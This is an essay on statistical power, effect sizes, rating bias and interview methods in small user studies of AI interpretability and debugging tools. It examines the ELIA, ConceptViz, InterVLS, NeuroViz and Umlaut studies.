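Times and test scores contain more information than a preference because they measure how much better each person did. To put different measures on one scale, researchers calculate the standardised difference, d, by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from their average. In a within-subjects design, they can use the standard deviation of the individual differences. If a tool saves people 5 minutes on average, and the savings have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, d is 0.5.

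The usual test for such paired results, the paired t-test, multiplies the observed d by the square root of the number of participants. With ten people, the product has to exceed 2.26 to be significant, so the observed d has to exceed 2.26/√10, or 0.72. A true difference of 0.72 would not be enough for reliable detection, because chance would push the observed difference below the line in about half of all studies. For 80% power, the true difference needs a margin of about 0.88 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical chance error in the average:

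(2.26 + 0.88) / √10 ≈ 1.0

This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power.

If researchers split the same ten people into two groups of five, differences between people no longer cancel out. The standard error of the difference between the groups becomes √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect is (2.31 + 0.89) × 0.63, or about 2.0 standard deviations.

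| Design | Smallest observed d that is significant | Minimum detectable effect at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, each using both tools | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 2 groups of 5 | 1.46 | 2.0 |
| 34 people, each using both tools | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 groups of 64 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Suppose a debugging task takes half an hour with the baseline, and that people's times and the time each person saves with the new tool both have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A study in which ten people use both tools will reliably detect an average saving of 10 minutes. If five people use each tool instead, the average saving has to be 20 minutes to be detected as reliably, so the new tool would have to cut the task to 10 minutes. Researchers can sometimes detect smaller effects by giving each person many short trials, as in the studies of feature visualisations.

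Whether an effect of 1.0 is reasonable to expect depends on the field. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) collected effect sizes from 599 papers presented between 2019 and 2023 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They divided the effects into thirds and used the median of each third as a guide to small, medium and large effects. The medians were 0.19, 0.52 and 1.38 for within-subjects designs, and 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09 for between-subjects designs.

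A study in which ten people use both tools has about a 31% chance of detecting the medium within-subjects effect. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 31 people, while detecting the medium between-subjects effect with the same power takes more than 80 people in each group. These figures are approximate, because papers standardise within-subjects effects in different ways. A researcher with good grounds to expect an effect of 1.38 could reasonably recruit ten people, since the power would be about 97%. An effect that large might be expected if the task were nearly impossible with the baseline. Published effects are a poor basis for expecting one, because many of them are probably overestimates.

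### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose a tool's true effect is 0.3, a saving of 3 minutes in the debugging example. With ten pairs, only an observed effect above 0.72 reaches significance, so any significant result in the tool's favour must show a saving of more than 7 minutes and overstate the true effect by a factor of at least 2.4. With two groups of five, the threshold is 1.46 and the factor is at least 4.8.

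Published results can overstate a tool's benefit even if nobody cheats. If many teams ran the same study with ten people, about one in seven would get a significant result. The others would get inconclusive results, and some would not publish them. A reader who saw only the significant studies would believe that the tool saved at least 7 minutes.

The error then spreads to later studies. A team that believed a published effect of 0.8 would calculate that it needed 15 people for 80% power. If the true effect was 0.3, the team would have only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and might wrongly conclude that its own version of the tool was worse.

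Consistent with this account, Ortloff and colleagues found that papers with smaller samples reported larger effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for between-subjects designs and −0.24 for within-subjects designs. They suggest that publication bias and reporting effect sizes only for significant results may be partly responsible. The pattern could also arise without bias if researchers who rightly expect a large effect recruit fewer people. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, but requiring small studies to reach significance for publication mathematically guarantees some exaggeration.

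### ELIA and the correlation that was not significant

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) provides a clear example. ELIA is a web application that shows non-specialists what happens inside a language model. It draws heat maps, scatter plots and graphs, and a second AI model explains them in words.

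Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had novice or intermediate experience with language models. The students answered three multiple-choice questions on each of ELIA's three pages. Eidt and Feldhus then compared experience with score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if there is no such tendency. The result was 0.30 (p = 0.23). Because the correlation was not significant, they suggest that ELIA "reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels".

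An approximate confidence interval shows how little the result rules out. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation r to a scale on which its uncertainty is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.31

The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.26 for 18 people. The 95% interval is 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.26, or −0.20 to 0.82, which converts back to correlations from about −0.19 to 0.67. The best single estimate is that experience helps, but the data are compatible both with no relation and with a strong one in which experienced students do much better.

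A study of this size has 80% power to detect a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62. To rule out correlations stronger than 0.2 in either direction, Eidt and Feldhus would have needed about 97 students, even if the observed correlation had been zero.

The questions were too easy, and testing more students would not have fixed that. Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. With nine questions each, the average novice got less than half a question wrong, so the correlation depends on at most about eight wrong answers out of 162. Without this ceiling effect, the test might have shown experts far ahead of novices.

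The study also had no baseline in which novices saw the same pictures without explanations. Even if experience made no difference to the scores, ELIA might not be the reason. Eidt and Feldhus report that students often relied on the facilitator for context, so some of the help may have come from the facilitator. The high scores do show that novices could answer these questions in these conditions.

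One result from the same 18 students was significant. They rated two of the pages higher than the page with the heat maps (p = 0.006), but Eidt and Feldhus used a test designed for separate groups of people, and here the same students rated all three pages.

### Twelve is normal, but not a justification

Studies this small are common. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all the papers from CHI 2014 and found that the most common sample size was 12, used in 57 studies (10% of those that reported a sample size). The median was 18, and a fifth of the studies had ten participants or fewer. After Caine removed extreme cases, in-person within-subjects experiments had an average of 17 participants.

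Caine calculates that a within-subjects study with 17 people and two conditions has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect. That seems too low. With 17 people, a paired t-test has a power of 0.49 for a d of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, and about 0.87 for a d of 0.8, conventionally a large one. So the average study could probably detect a large effect, but it would miss a medium one about half the time.

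Few researchers seem to calculate how many participants they need before they start a study. Ortloff and colleagues cite a review by Eiselmayer and others, who found that only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used this calculation, called power analysis. The 2026 study of PatchLens, a visualisation tool tested with 61 learners, is unusual in reporting its minimum detectable effect.

Caine warns researchers not to choose a sample size just because others have used it. She is equally critical of reviewers who reject a paper because its sample is "too small" without saying what it is too small for. No particular number of participants makes a study valid, and each extra participant adds a little less than the one before. Both warnings seem right, since twelve people may be plenty for listing interface problems but far too few for comparing two good tools.

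Lakens (2022) argues in *Sample Size Justification* that limited money and time are legitimate reasons for a small sample. He recommends that researchers in this position state the smallest effect that could reach significance, the expected width of the confidence interval, and the power for a range of effects. A paired study with ten people could report the first of these in one sentence: "Only differences above 0.72 standard deviations could be significant."

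Lakens also points out that even a little data improves a decision that somebody has to make anyway. Suppose a company must choose between two viewers, and the better one has an advantage of 0.3. If ten employees try both and the company buys the one with the better average, it will choose correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, although the result will usually be far from significant. This is a sensible way to buy software, but publishing a claim that one viewer is better requires stronger evidence.

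### Ten people from the wrong population

None of these formulas measures how closely the participants resemble the people the tool is for. Suppose that 90% of students who have just taken a deep learning course can find a planted fault with a new viewer, but only 50% of working engineers can. If 900 out of 1,000 such students succeed, the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%. The 90% estimate is accurate for students but 40 percentage points too high for engineers, and recruiting another thousand students would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

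The choice of participants also affects which problems a study finds. Suppose a viewer uses a term that every student has recently learned but 40% of engineers misunderstand, so that p is 0.4 for engineers and 0 for students. Ten engineers would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. No number of students would reveal it, because 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for every n. Nielsen and Landauer listed the representativeness of the test users as one of the factors that affect λ, and Nielsen stressed that his formula only holds for comparable users who will use a product in similar ways.

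Caine excluded CHI 2014 studies with extreme sample sizes and found that, of the remaining studies that said whether their participants were students, 19% used only students. She adds that students who take part are unlikely to be typical even of other students. Weighting results by age or experience can sometimes correct a large sample with too few people of some kind, but it cannot correct a sample with none.

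For a tool with two distinct groups of users, Nielsen recommends testing three or four people from each. A researcher who has already watched ten students and can run four more sessions should therefore run them with engineers. If a problem affects 40% of engineers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the four will encounter it.

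## ConceptViz and the evidence from ratings and interviews

Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz, a tool for finding concepts inside a language model, and all said they would use it again. Apart from two worked examples, *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) relies on ratings and interviews to show that the tool works. These can reveal things that task scores miss, but participants who want to be helpful can distort them.

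### Searching 426,000 features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Gemma-2-2b, the small Google model in the study, has 26 layers and uses lists of 2,304 numbers. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated subjects.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that describes the same list in a more readable way. Researchers train it to turn the 2,304 numbers, x, into a longer list, z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then to rebuild x from z:

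z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the W and b terms are weights that the autoencoder learns, and f is typically a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in z is a feature. Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to respond to something fairly specific, such as mentions of plants. Each layer of Gemma-2-2b has an autoencoder with 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000.

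Nobody could read through all the features, so another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a short label for each one based on the texts that activated it most. When the user types in a concept, ConceptViz searches these labels, shows which layers have the closest matches, and draws a layer's features as a map. The user can then pick a feature, read texts that activate it, and test new texts on it.

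The last step is steering, which means changing how active a feature is while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × the feature's column of W₂

A positive strength pushes the model towards the feature's concept and a negative one pushes it away. If a feature represents plants, a story about a garden should mention more plants as the strength goes up.

In one worked example, an expert searched for "plant" and chose a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz plots texts by how strongly they activate a feature and how well they match its label. A text about a factory stood out because it activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. The feature evidently responded to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation, so the label was incomplete. This is a good existence proof, in Subramonyam and Hullman's sense, because the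 expert learned something about the model that other people can check.

### Eighty minutes with twelve students

Li and colleagues recruited undergraduate and master's students who had taken part in research on language models. All of them knew something about sparse autoencoders, and three had worked on explaining AI systems. Each received $20 for a session with four 20-minute phases.

The session began with an introduction and a demonstration of the tool. In the second phase, every student had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". In the third, they chose their own subject, such as food or history, and tried to find and validate at least one meaningful feature. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

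The guided search could have produced the study's best evidence, but Li and colleagues do not report which features the students chose, how long they took or what would have counted as a correct choice. They had permission to record the students' results, so they may well have had the data. To give the search a known answer, they could have collected a few hundred angry, sad or fearful sentences and a few hundred neutral ones, then ranked the features by how well they separated the two sets. "Negative emotions" is a broad concept, so any of the top ten features could fairly have counted as correct. Neuronpedia, the public website that supplied the labels, also lets people browse features, so it would have been a natural baseline.

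The free exploration results are just as unclear. Li and colleagues write that many participants discovered new and unexpected behaviour in the features, but they give no examples from the students and do not say whether anyone checked these discoveries.

The questionnaire had ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The lowest average was 4.33, for how easy the tool is to learn, and the highest was 4.67, for both the overall workflow and willingness to use the tool again. Of the 120 ratings, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and four were neutral. All ten statements were favourable to the tool, so a student who tended to agree with everything would have given it high marks. Brooke's SUS reduces this problem by alternating positive and negative statements.

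The interviews are more informative because several students named specific faults. One said that the map did not always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and suggested using the query to help lay it out. Others wanted smoother colour transitions between groups of features, more automatic suggestions of explanations and example sentences, and an overview of the language model's architecture. These results are useful for a formative study, and it doesn't matter much that only one student raised each point.

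The student who criticised the map also said that steering could take several attempts to produce a meaningful insight. This may be a serious problem, because if users keep changing the prompt and the strength until the output fits the label, steering will seem to confirm almost any label. It would be safer to fix the prompts and strengths in advance and have the outputs judged by someone who does not know which feature was steered.

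Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only people with prior knowledge of sparse autoencoders, so the study may have missed difficulties that novices would have. They add that the guided tasks were designed to demonstrate the tool's core functions and may not reflect the complexity of real research. Even so, they conclude that ConceptViz helps researchers build "more accurate mental models" of features. Supporting that conclusion would require a measure of accuracy and a comparison. They also say that the tool significantly reduces the time needed to find suitable features, but their only support is one student's comment that it was quick.

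### What a narrow interval leaves out

The questionnaire results include the number of people who gave each rating, which is enough to calculate 95% confidence intervals. These are approximate, since ratings are whole numbers and cannot go above 5.

| Statement | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is easy to learn | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.02 to 4.65 |
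| The input view helps me verify features | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.42 | 3.91 to 4.92 |
| I will use the tool again | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4.67 | 4.35 to 4.98 |

Twelve people are enough to show that similar students, questioned in the same way, would also give high ratings on average, but not enough to rank the tool's six views. The views' average ratings ranged from 4.42 to 4.58, a gap that two students could have closed by each rating the lower view one point higher.

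The intervals are fairly narrow because the students largely agreed with each other. But they would also have agreed if they had all been equally polite. An average rating has three parts:

average rating = true average opinion + shared bias + chance error

As with preferences biased by politeness, a larger sample of ratings reduces only the chance error, which is all that a confidence interval measures. Suppose that students add half a point to be kind, so that their true average willingness to use ConceptViz again is 4.17 rather than 4.67. The interval from twelve students, 4.35 to 4.98, misses the true value. With 1,200 students and the same spread of answers, the interval would run from 4.64 to 4.69 and look much more convincing, but it would still be centred half a point too high.

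### Favouring the interviewer's phone

The half-point figure is invented, but researchers have measured this kind of bias. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) briefly interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. The figure of 2.5 that Ko and colleagues cited comes from this experiment.

In the first part, 200 people watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player and asked for an honest opinion on which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Only 56 people correctly said they looked the same. Another 103 preferred the phone with her player and 41 preferred the other one, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

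The bias was strongest when a foreign interviewer with a translator questioned rickshaw drivers, who chose the interviewer's phone 35 times and the other phone 7 times. The students are a closer comparison for ConceptViz. They chose the interviewer's phone 49 times and the other phone 25 times, even though they were familiar with technology and similar to the interviewers in social status.

In the second part, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly blurry and jerky. One student out of 50 preferred the bad video when the interviewer had no connection with either, and ten out of 50 did when she said that the bad one used her player. Among rickshaw drivers, the number rose from four to 27 with the foreign interviewer and to 18 with a local one.

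Interview participants can give detailed, confident answers that are wrong. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for its "better frame rate" and clear resolution. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely believed they saw a difference.

These ratios do not apply directly to ConceptViz. In the Bangalore interviews, people chose between two products in two or three minutes, whereas the ConceptViz students spent an hour with one tool before rating it. More experience might make people less suggestible, or an hour with a friendly researcher might make them more reluctant to criticise. Li and colleagues explained the motivation for their research and demonstrated the tool before the students used it, so the students could probably tell which answers would please the researchers. The study gives no way of estimating how much this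 affected the ratings.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Even honest ratings can be a poor guide to performance. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals show that the gap between ratings and performance can be large. Each participant saw 24 meals, and the simulated AI system was right about 75% of the time.

Of the 65 people who judged the meals themselves with both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients to the examples of similar meals. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the examples. The 183 people who instead predicted the system's decisions were right 64% of the time with either kind, but 62% of them preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

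The ratings matched performance on whether explanations helped. People who saw explanations found the system more helpful than people who received advice alone, and they were also more accurate, at 74% compared with 68%. But the ratings did not match performance on which kind of explanation was better at exposing errors. Preference for one kind also did not predict overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two.

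Preferences can also depend on how researchers run the session. Buçinca and colleagues had another eleven people judge the meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples. If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online experiment, eight or more of eleven would do so about 2% of the time. Thinking aloud may have changed how they used the explanations, but these eleven were mostly graduate students and met the researchers in person, which might also explain the difference.

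Later studies also have mixed results. Ratings and performance agreed for the VERA dashboard but conflicted for the reasoning graphs in *Graphionale*, so researchers have to measure both to know whether they agree for a particular tool.

### How to get evidence from an interview

An interview can still show why somebody failed, what they misunderstood or what they would do next, which a score can't. The answers are most useful when they describe events. A researcher who asks "How did the map help you?" assumes that it did. Asking "Which feature did you choose, and what would have made you reject it?" leaves room for an unfavourable answer, and the researcher can compare the reply with a screen recording.

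Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts rather than opinions, checking the answers against other data, and keeping the interviewer as separate as possible from any particular design. For ConceptViz, a researcher from another group could have done the interviews and truthfully said that she had no part in building it. She would need to know enough about sparse autoencoders to ask good follow-up questions. Participants could also have filled in the questionnaire on a computer with nobody watching. In a laboratory experiment, Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or to an interviewer over an intercom, and found less bias towards socially desirable answers on the computer.

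Researchers then usually turn hours of conversation into findings by coding, which means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages about the same thing. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, wrote a codebook with a definition of each code, rules for when to use it and when not to, and example quotations. Two people coded some of the same interviews separately so that the team could find and discuss codes the two had applied differently.

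A common measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 comments and each marks ten as complaints, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90% of the comments, but would agree on about 82% if each had marked ten at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Guest and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.82 and reviewed any code that scored 0.5 or less. Li and colleagues do not describe how they coded their interviews or chose their quotations, so readers cannot tell whether the quoted comments are typical.

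Agreement between coders shows only that they read the comments in the same way. To test whether their interpretation is right, researchers should also look for negative cases, which are people or events that do not fit it. The four neutral ratings of ConceptViz are an obvious place to start. Two of them were for the view in which users test a feature on their own text, yet Li and colleagues quote only praise for that view. The two students who gave those ratings might have had nothing to say, or they might have found a case where the test misled them.

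### Whether twelve interviews are enough

Researchers often stop interviewing when new interviews stop producing new information, a point called saturation. Guest and colleagues studied when this happens, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, mostly sex workers, about how women discuss sex and how accurately they report their own behaviour to researchers. After every six interviews, they recorded how the codebook had changed.

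The 30 interviews from Ghana produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) came from the first six interviews and 100 (92%) from the first twelve. The 30 interviews from Nigeria added only five codes, and only one of those was new in substance. Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had largely occurred within twelve interviews. Many researchers have since cited this number to justify their own sample sizes.

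In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object both to this use of the number and to the idea behind it. They point out that the original result came from a fairly uniform group who answered similar questions on a narrow subject, and that Guest and colleagues themselves said it would not apply to unstructured, exploratory interviews. They also argue that broad codes make early saturation likely. If "problems with the map" is a code, the first complaint about the map creates it, and ten different complaints afterwards add no new codes.

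Braun and Clarke's deeper objection is about what a code is. Researchers who count codes until no new ones appear assume that meanings are already present in the transcripts. In Braun and Clarke's method, reflexive thematic analysis, researchers create meaning by interpreting what people said, and they may split, merge or abandon codes as their understanding changes. Another reading could always produce a new interpretation, so there is no natural point at which to stop. Braun and Clarke accept that saturation makes sense for methods with a fixed codebook. For their own, they prefer to judge how much relevant information the participants provide, and they acknowledge that time and money often determine the number of participants.

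The two sides agree more about simple complaints than about complex ideas. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi examined 25 interviews and distinguished between hearing about an issue and fully understanding it. According to Braun and Clarke, the three researchers had identified the range of common issues after nine interviews, but they needed 16 to 24 to understand some less common, more abstract issues and never fully understood others.

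For a study like ConceptViz's, twelve interviews are probably enough to hear the most common complaints about the interface, provided that the participants are similar and all answer the same questions. They may not be enough to understand how people decide that a feature represents a concept, because that depends on what they know, which texts they try and how readily they doubt a label. Researchers may also need more people if they want to look for cases that contradict their interpretation. Guest and colleagues cite Kuzel's recommendation of six to eight interviews for a uniform group and twelve to twenty when looking for such cases, but they note that he gave no evidence for these numbers.

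Saturation does not protect against bias either. If every student politely praises the workflow, the researchers will stop hearing anything new after two or three interviews.

### Ten students with a target, thirty-one with a questionnaire

The studies of InterVLS and NeuroViz help separate the effect of the measure from the effect of sample size. InterVLS had ten participants and a target that anyone could check, while NeuroViz had 31 participants and relied mostly on what they said about the tools.

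The stand-in model in InterVLS decides whether a photograph contains a bicycle by adding up weighted evidence from 584 named visual concepts, such as "wheel". Users press a button to make a concept count for more or less, and the tool then retrains the stand-in and displays its new score. According to *InterVLS*, the students took an average of seven minutes to beat the original classifier's score for bicycles and four minutes for television monitors.

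The InterVLS result is a model's score, which students could not raise by being polite, so it avoids the bias that Dell and colleagues measured. It is still unclear what the students understood, because the tool displayed charts of how changing each concept would affect performance, and a student could have succeeded by following them. An automatic procedure that did the same would have been a useful baseline. The paper also describes no test on new photographs, which would have shown whether the model improved on pictures other than those used to calculate the displayed score. The students may have been faster on the second task because they had learned how to use the tool or because television monitors were easier.

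Nine of the ten students expanded the list of concepts from ten to twenty. The tenth preferred to change only a few at a time "so I can identify the root cause for each change". Students who changed many concepts at once could have reached the target without knowing which change had mattered. A reader would need both the scores and the interviews to notice this possibility.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh had three times as many participants, and their averages are reasonably precise. The 95% interval for NeuroViz's average SUS score is about 76 to 86, well above the usual benchmark. But its narrow lead over TensorFlow Playground was not statistically significant. When the students named the most effective tool, 12 chose TensorFlow Playground and 10 chose NeuroViz. The paper does not mention any attempt to hide which tool the researchers had built.

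Some of the results are stronger than Sharma and Rawassizadeh thought. They compared NeuroViz with six tools, which increases the risk of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by either multiplying each p-value by six or dividing the threshold of 0.05 by six. They did both, so they corrected twice. With a single correction, NeuroViz had significantly better usability scores than five of the six tools, instead of the four they reported. It also had a significantly lower reported workload than five tools, where they had found no significant differences.

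The procedure also has a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Sharma and Rawassizadeh write that everyone tried all seven tools in random order in one session, but later say they evaluated two of them in a separate phase of data collection. If so, differences between the phases could have affected the comparisons with those two.

The measures limit the conclusions more than the sample does, because they don't show whether a student could explain how a network learns. The students rated how well they had accomplished their task with NeuroViz at 4.35 out of 5, although they had no assigned task. The paper also reports that over 70% of participants came to see neural network training as more transparent. However, only 26 of the 31 participants gave a clear answer, and the figure is based on 19 of those 26. The question was also about the tools in general.

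Thirty-one people would have been enough for a good test of that. NeuroViz animates how errors change a network's weights, so researchers could pause the training and ask students whether a particular weight is about to rise or fall. Each student could answer one set of questions with NeuroViz and another with TensorFlow Playground, with half starting on each tool. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. But students who learn the principle from the first tool would still know it when they used the second, so the researchers might have to compare separate groups, which would require many more people.

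## Umlaut and fifteen developers debugging with and without the tool

A neural network program can contain a serious bug and still run without an error message. For example, if the programmer forgets one line, the only symptom may be that the network classifies 60% of its photographs correctly instead of 77%. Umlaut is a tool that looks for the causes of these failures. *UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) reports a study in which the researchers inserted bugs into two short programs and counted how many of them fifteen people found with and without the tool. With Umlaut, people found one more bug out of three on average. This is good evidence that the tool helped with those bugs, but the researchers inserted only bugs that Umlaut checks for.

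### From a warning to a line of code

Umlaut works with Keras, a popular library for writing neural networks. The programmer adds three lines of code, and Umlaut runs ten checks. Some inspect the network's structure before training starts, and others run after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For example, the overfitting check warns the programmer if error on separate validation data has risen since the last epoch while error on the training data has not.

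Schoop and colleagues took the checks from textbooks, lecture notes, experts' blogs and default settings. Each warning includes an explanation of the problem and a suggested fix, often with code to copy, and some link to the suspect line of the program. The warnings appear on a web page next to graphs of the network's error and accuracy. Clicking a warning highlights the epochs in which it occurred, which helps the user tell a real trend from one noisy epoch.

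### Two programs with three bugs each

The participants came from university mailing lists. A survey screened out both experts and people unfamiliar with machine learning, since the tool is for non-experts. Fourteen were graduate students and one was an undergraduate. Nine had retrained the last layers of an existing network, and four had developed new models. Each received $20 for a video call of less than an hour.

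Both programs were versions of the same script, which is under 35 lines long and trains a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs that the NeuralVis study also used. Without bugs, the script trains the network to about 77% accuracy in less than a minute.

| Program | Planted bug | Damage to accuracy | Matching Umlaut warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No softmax step, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities | High | Missing softmax layer |
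| A | Dropout, which randomly ignores some neurons during training, set to 80% | Medium | High dropout rate |
| A | Pixel values left between 0 and 255 instead of rescaled | Low | Input data exceeds typical limits |
| B | Learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, at −1,000 instead of 0.001 | High | Learning rate outside the usual range |
| B | No activation functions, so that stacked layers act as a single simple one | Medium | Missing activation functions |
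| B | Validation photographs taken from the training data | Low | Check validation accuracy |

Each participant debugged one program with Umlaut and the other without it, spending up to 15 minutes on each. In both conditions they used Visual Studio Code, a code editor with automatic suggestions, and could run the program and search the web. The researcher told them that the program had several bugs and that a correct version could reach 77%. The researcher could explain Umlaut's interface but not help with the debugging.

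A bug counted as found if the participant named its cause aloud, and as fixed only if the repair was complete. Adding activation functions to only some layers did not count as a fix.

### 42 bugs with Umlaut and 27 without

Participants found an average of 2.8 bugs and fixed 2.5 with Umlaut, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it. These averages imply that the fifteen participants together found 42 of 45 bugs with the tool and 27 of 45 without it.

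Schoop and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two scores by size and tests whether they mostly favour one condition. They report p = 0.004 for both bugs found and bugs fixed. Their test statistics, 2.67 and 2.65, give this value only in a one-sided test, which doesn't test whether the tool makes people worse at debugging. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still clearly significant.

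Because each participant debugged both with and without Umlaut, fifteen people were enough to detect a difference this large, but not to measure it precisely. If participants' scores with and without the tool were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 0.4 to 1.6 bugs. The average and standard deviation with Umlaut imply that twelve people found all three bugs and the other three found two. Given this ceiling effect, the gain might have been larger with harder programs.

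This is a much stronger result than the perfect completion rate in the NeuralVis study. Because Schoop and colleagues had planted the bugs, they could distinguish a correct diagnosis from a confident wrong one. They also had a baseline, in which participants found 27 bugs without Umlaut. If every participant had used the tool, finding 42 out of 45 bugs would have made its effect look larger than it was.

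The scoring has gaps. Participants who repeated the explanation in a warning were credited with finding the bug whether or not they understood it, so the result reflects performance more than understanding. Schoop and colleagues also don't report how many false diagnoses participants made. A participant who named every line as a possible bug could have earned full marks for finding the bugs.

Still, a tool can point to the right place without helping much. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students a tool that ranked the lines of an ordinary program by how likely they were to be faulty. Of ten participants who clicked on the faulty line, nine kept using the tool, for another ten minutes on average. The tool did not explain its rankings, and many participants wanted an explanation. Umlaut provides explanations, and several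 of its users praised them.

### How counterbalancing deals with practice

If everyone had debugged the first program without Umlaut and the second with it, the researchers could not have told how much of the improvement came from practice with the editor, the dataset and the layout of the code.

Schoop and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the conditions and the order of the programs, which gives four sequences. In an invented example, a person who starts with program A and has no tool finds 1.2 bugs in it. Using Umlaut adds 1.0, working on a program second adds 0.4, and working on program B, which is slightly easier, adds 0.2.

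| First program | Second program | Bugs found with Umlaut | Bugs found without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with Umlaut | B without | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B with Umlaut | A without | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A without | B with Umlaut | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B without | A with Umlaut | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The four sequences average exactly 1.0, which is the right answer, although none of them gives it by itself. Practice and the easier program each help Umlaut in half of the sequences and the baseline in the other half.

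Fifteen people do not divide evenly into four groups. If three people followed the first sequence and four followed each of the others, the estimate would be 1.04, so the imbalance would hardly matter.

A more serious problem arises if people learn more from one condition than from the other. Umlaut's warnings explain common mistakes, so someone who has just read about activation functions may remember to check them in the next program, even without the tool. If starting with Umlaut adds 0.8 to the second score rather than 0.4, the average difference in the example falls to 0.8. Counterbalancing would then make the tool look less useful than it is, because people would still be using what it taught them when they worked without it.

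One participant described a different order effect. After using Umlaut, this person felt more compelled to read the whole program from top to bottom when the tool was no longer available. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing only the first program each person debugged, but that would leave groups of seven and eight, too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Schoop and colleagues report only results that combine both orders.

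### What fifteen minutes can hide

A time limit makes sessions comparable because nobody can raise their score by working longer. It also let Schoop and colleagues fit two programs and the training into one call. They counted bugs rather than measuring how long people took, which avoids a common problem with time limits.

When someone runs out of time, the researchers know only that they needed longer than the limit. Suppose five developers fix a program with a new tool in 4, 6, 8, 12 and 14 minutes. Without the tool, three others fix it in 5, 7 and 9 minutes, and two are still working at the 15-minute limit. The average for those who finished is 8.8 minutes with the tool and 7 minutes without it, so the tool seems to slow people down. Recording the unfinished attempts as 15 minutes raises the second average to 10.2, but this is still too low. If those two would have needed 25 and 40 minutes,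 the true average is 17.2.

If more than half of each group finishes, researchers can compare medians without guessing how long the others would have taken. Here the median is 8 minutes with the tool and 9 without, however long the two slowest people would have taken. Researchers can also use survival analysis, which handles data where some times are known only to exceed a limit.

In Parnin and Orso's study, the tool's measured benefit depended on which participants were compared. Of 24 participants given 30 minutes per task, 18 repaired a Tetris game but only ten repaired a harder program that reads XML files. Among the ten who solved both, those with the tool repaired Tetris in about 9 minutes on average and those without it in about 14, a significant difference. For the whole group the difference was not significant, and the tool gave no significant advantage on the harder program. Parnin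 and Orso suggest that the benefit may be limited to experts. This is plausible, but they identified the strong participants by whether they finished, and the tool may have affected who finished.

A short time limit can also favour a tool that gives quick hints. Umlaut can raise its first warnings within a minute, while someone without it has to read the code, form a theory and search the web. Suppose people with Umlaut find 2.8 bugs in 15 minutes and 2.9 in 45, while people without it find 1.8 and 2.7. The advantage would shrink from 1.0 to 0.2, and Umlaut would be valuable mainly for saving time rather than for revealing bugs that people would otherwise miss. Participants agreed that it helped them find bugs they would not have noticed (4.3 out of 5), but they might have noticed those bugs if they had been given more than 15 minutes.

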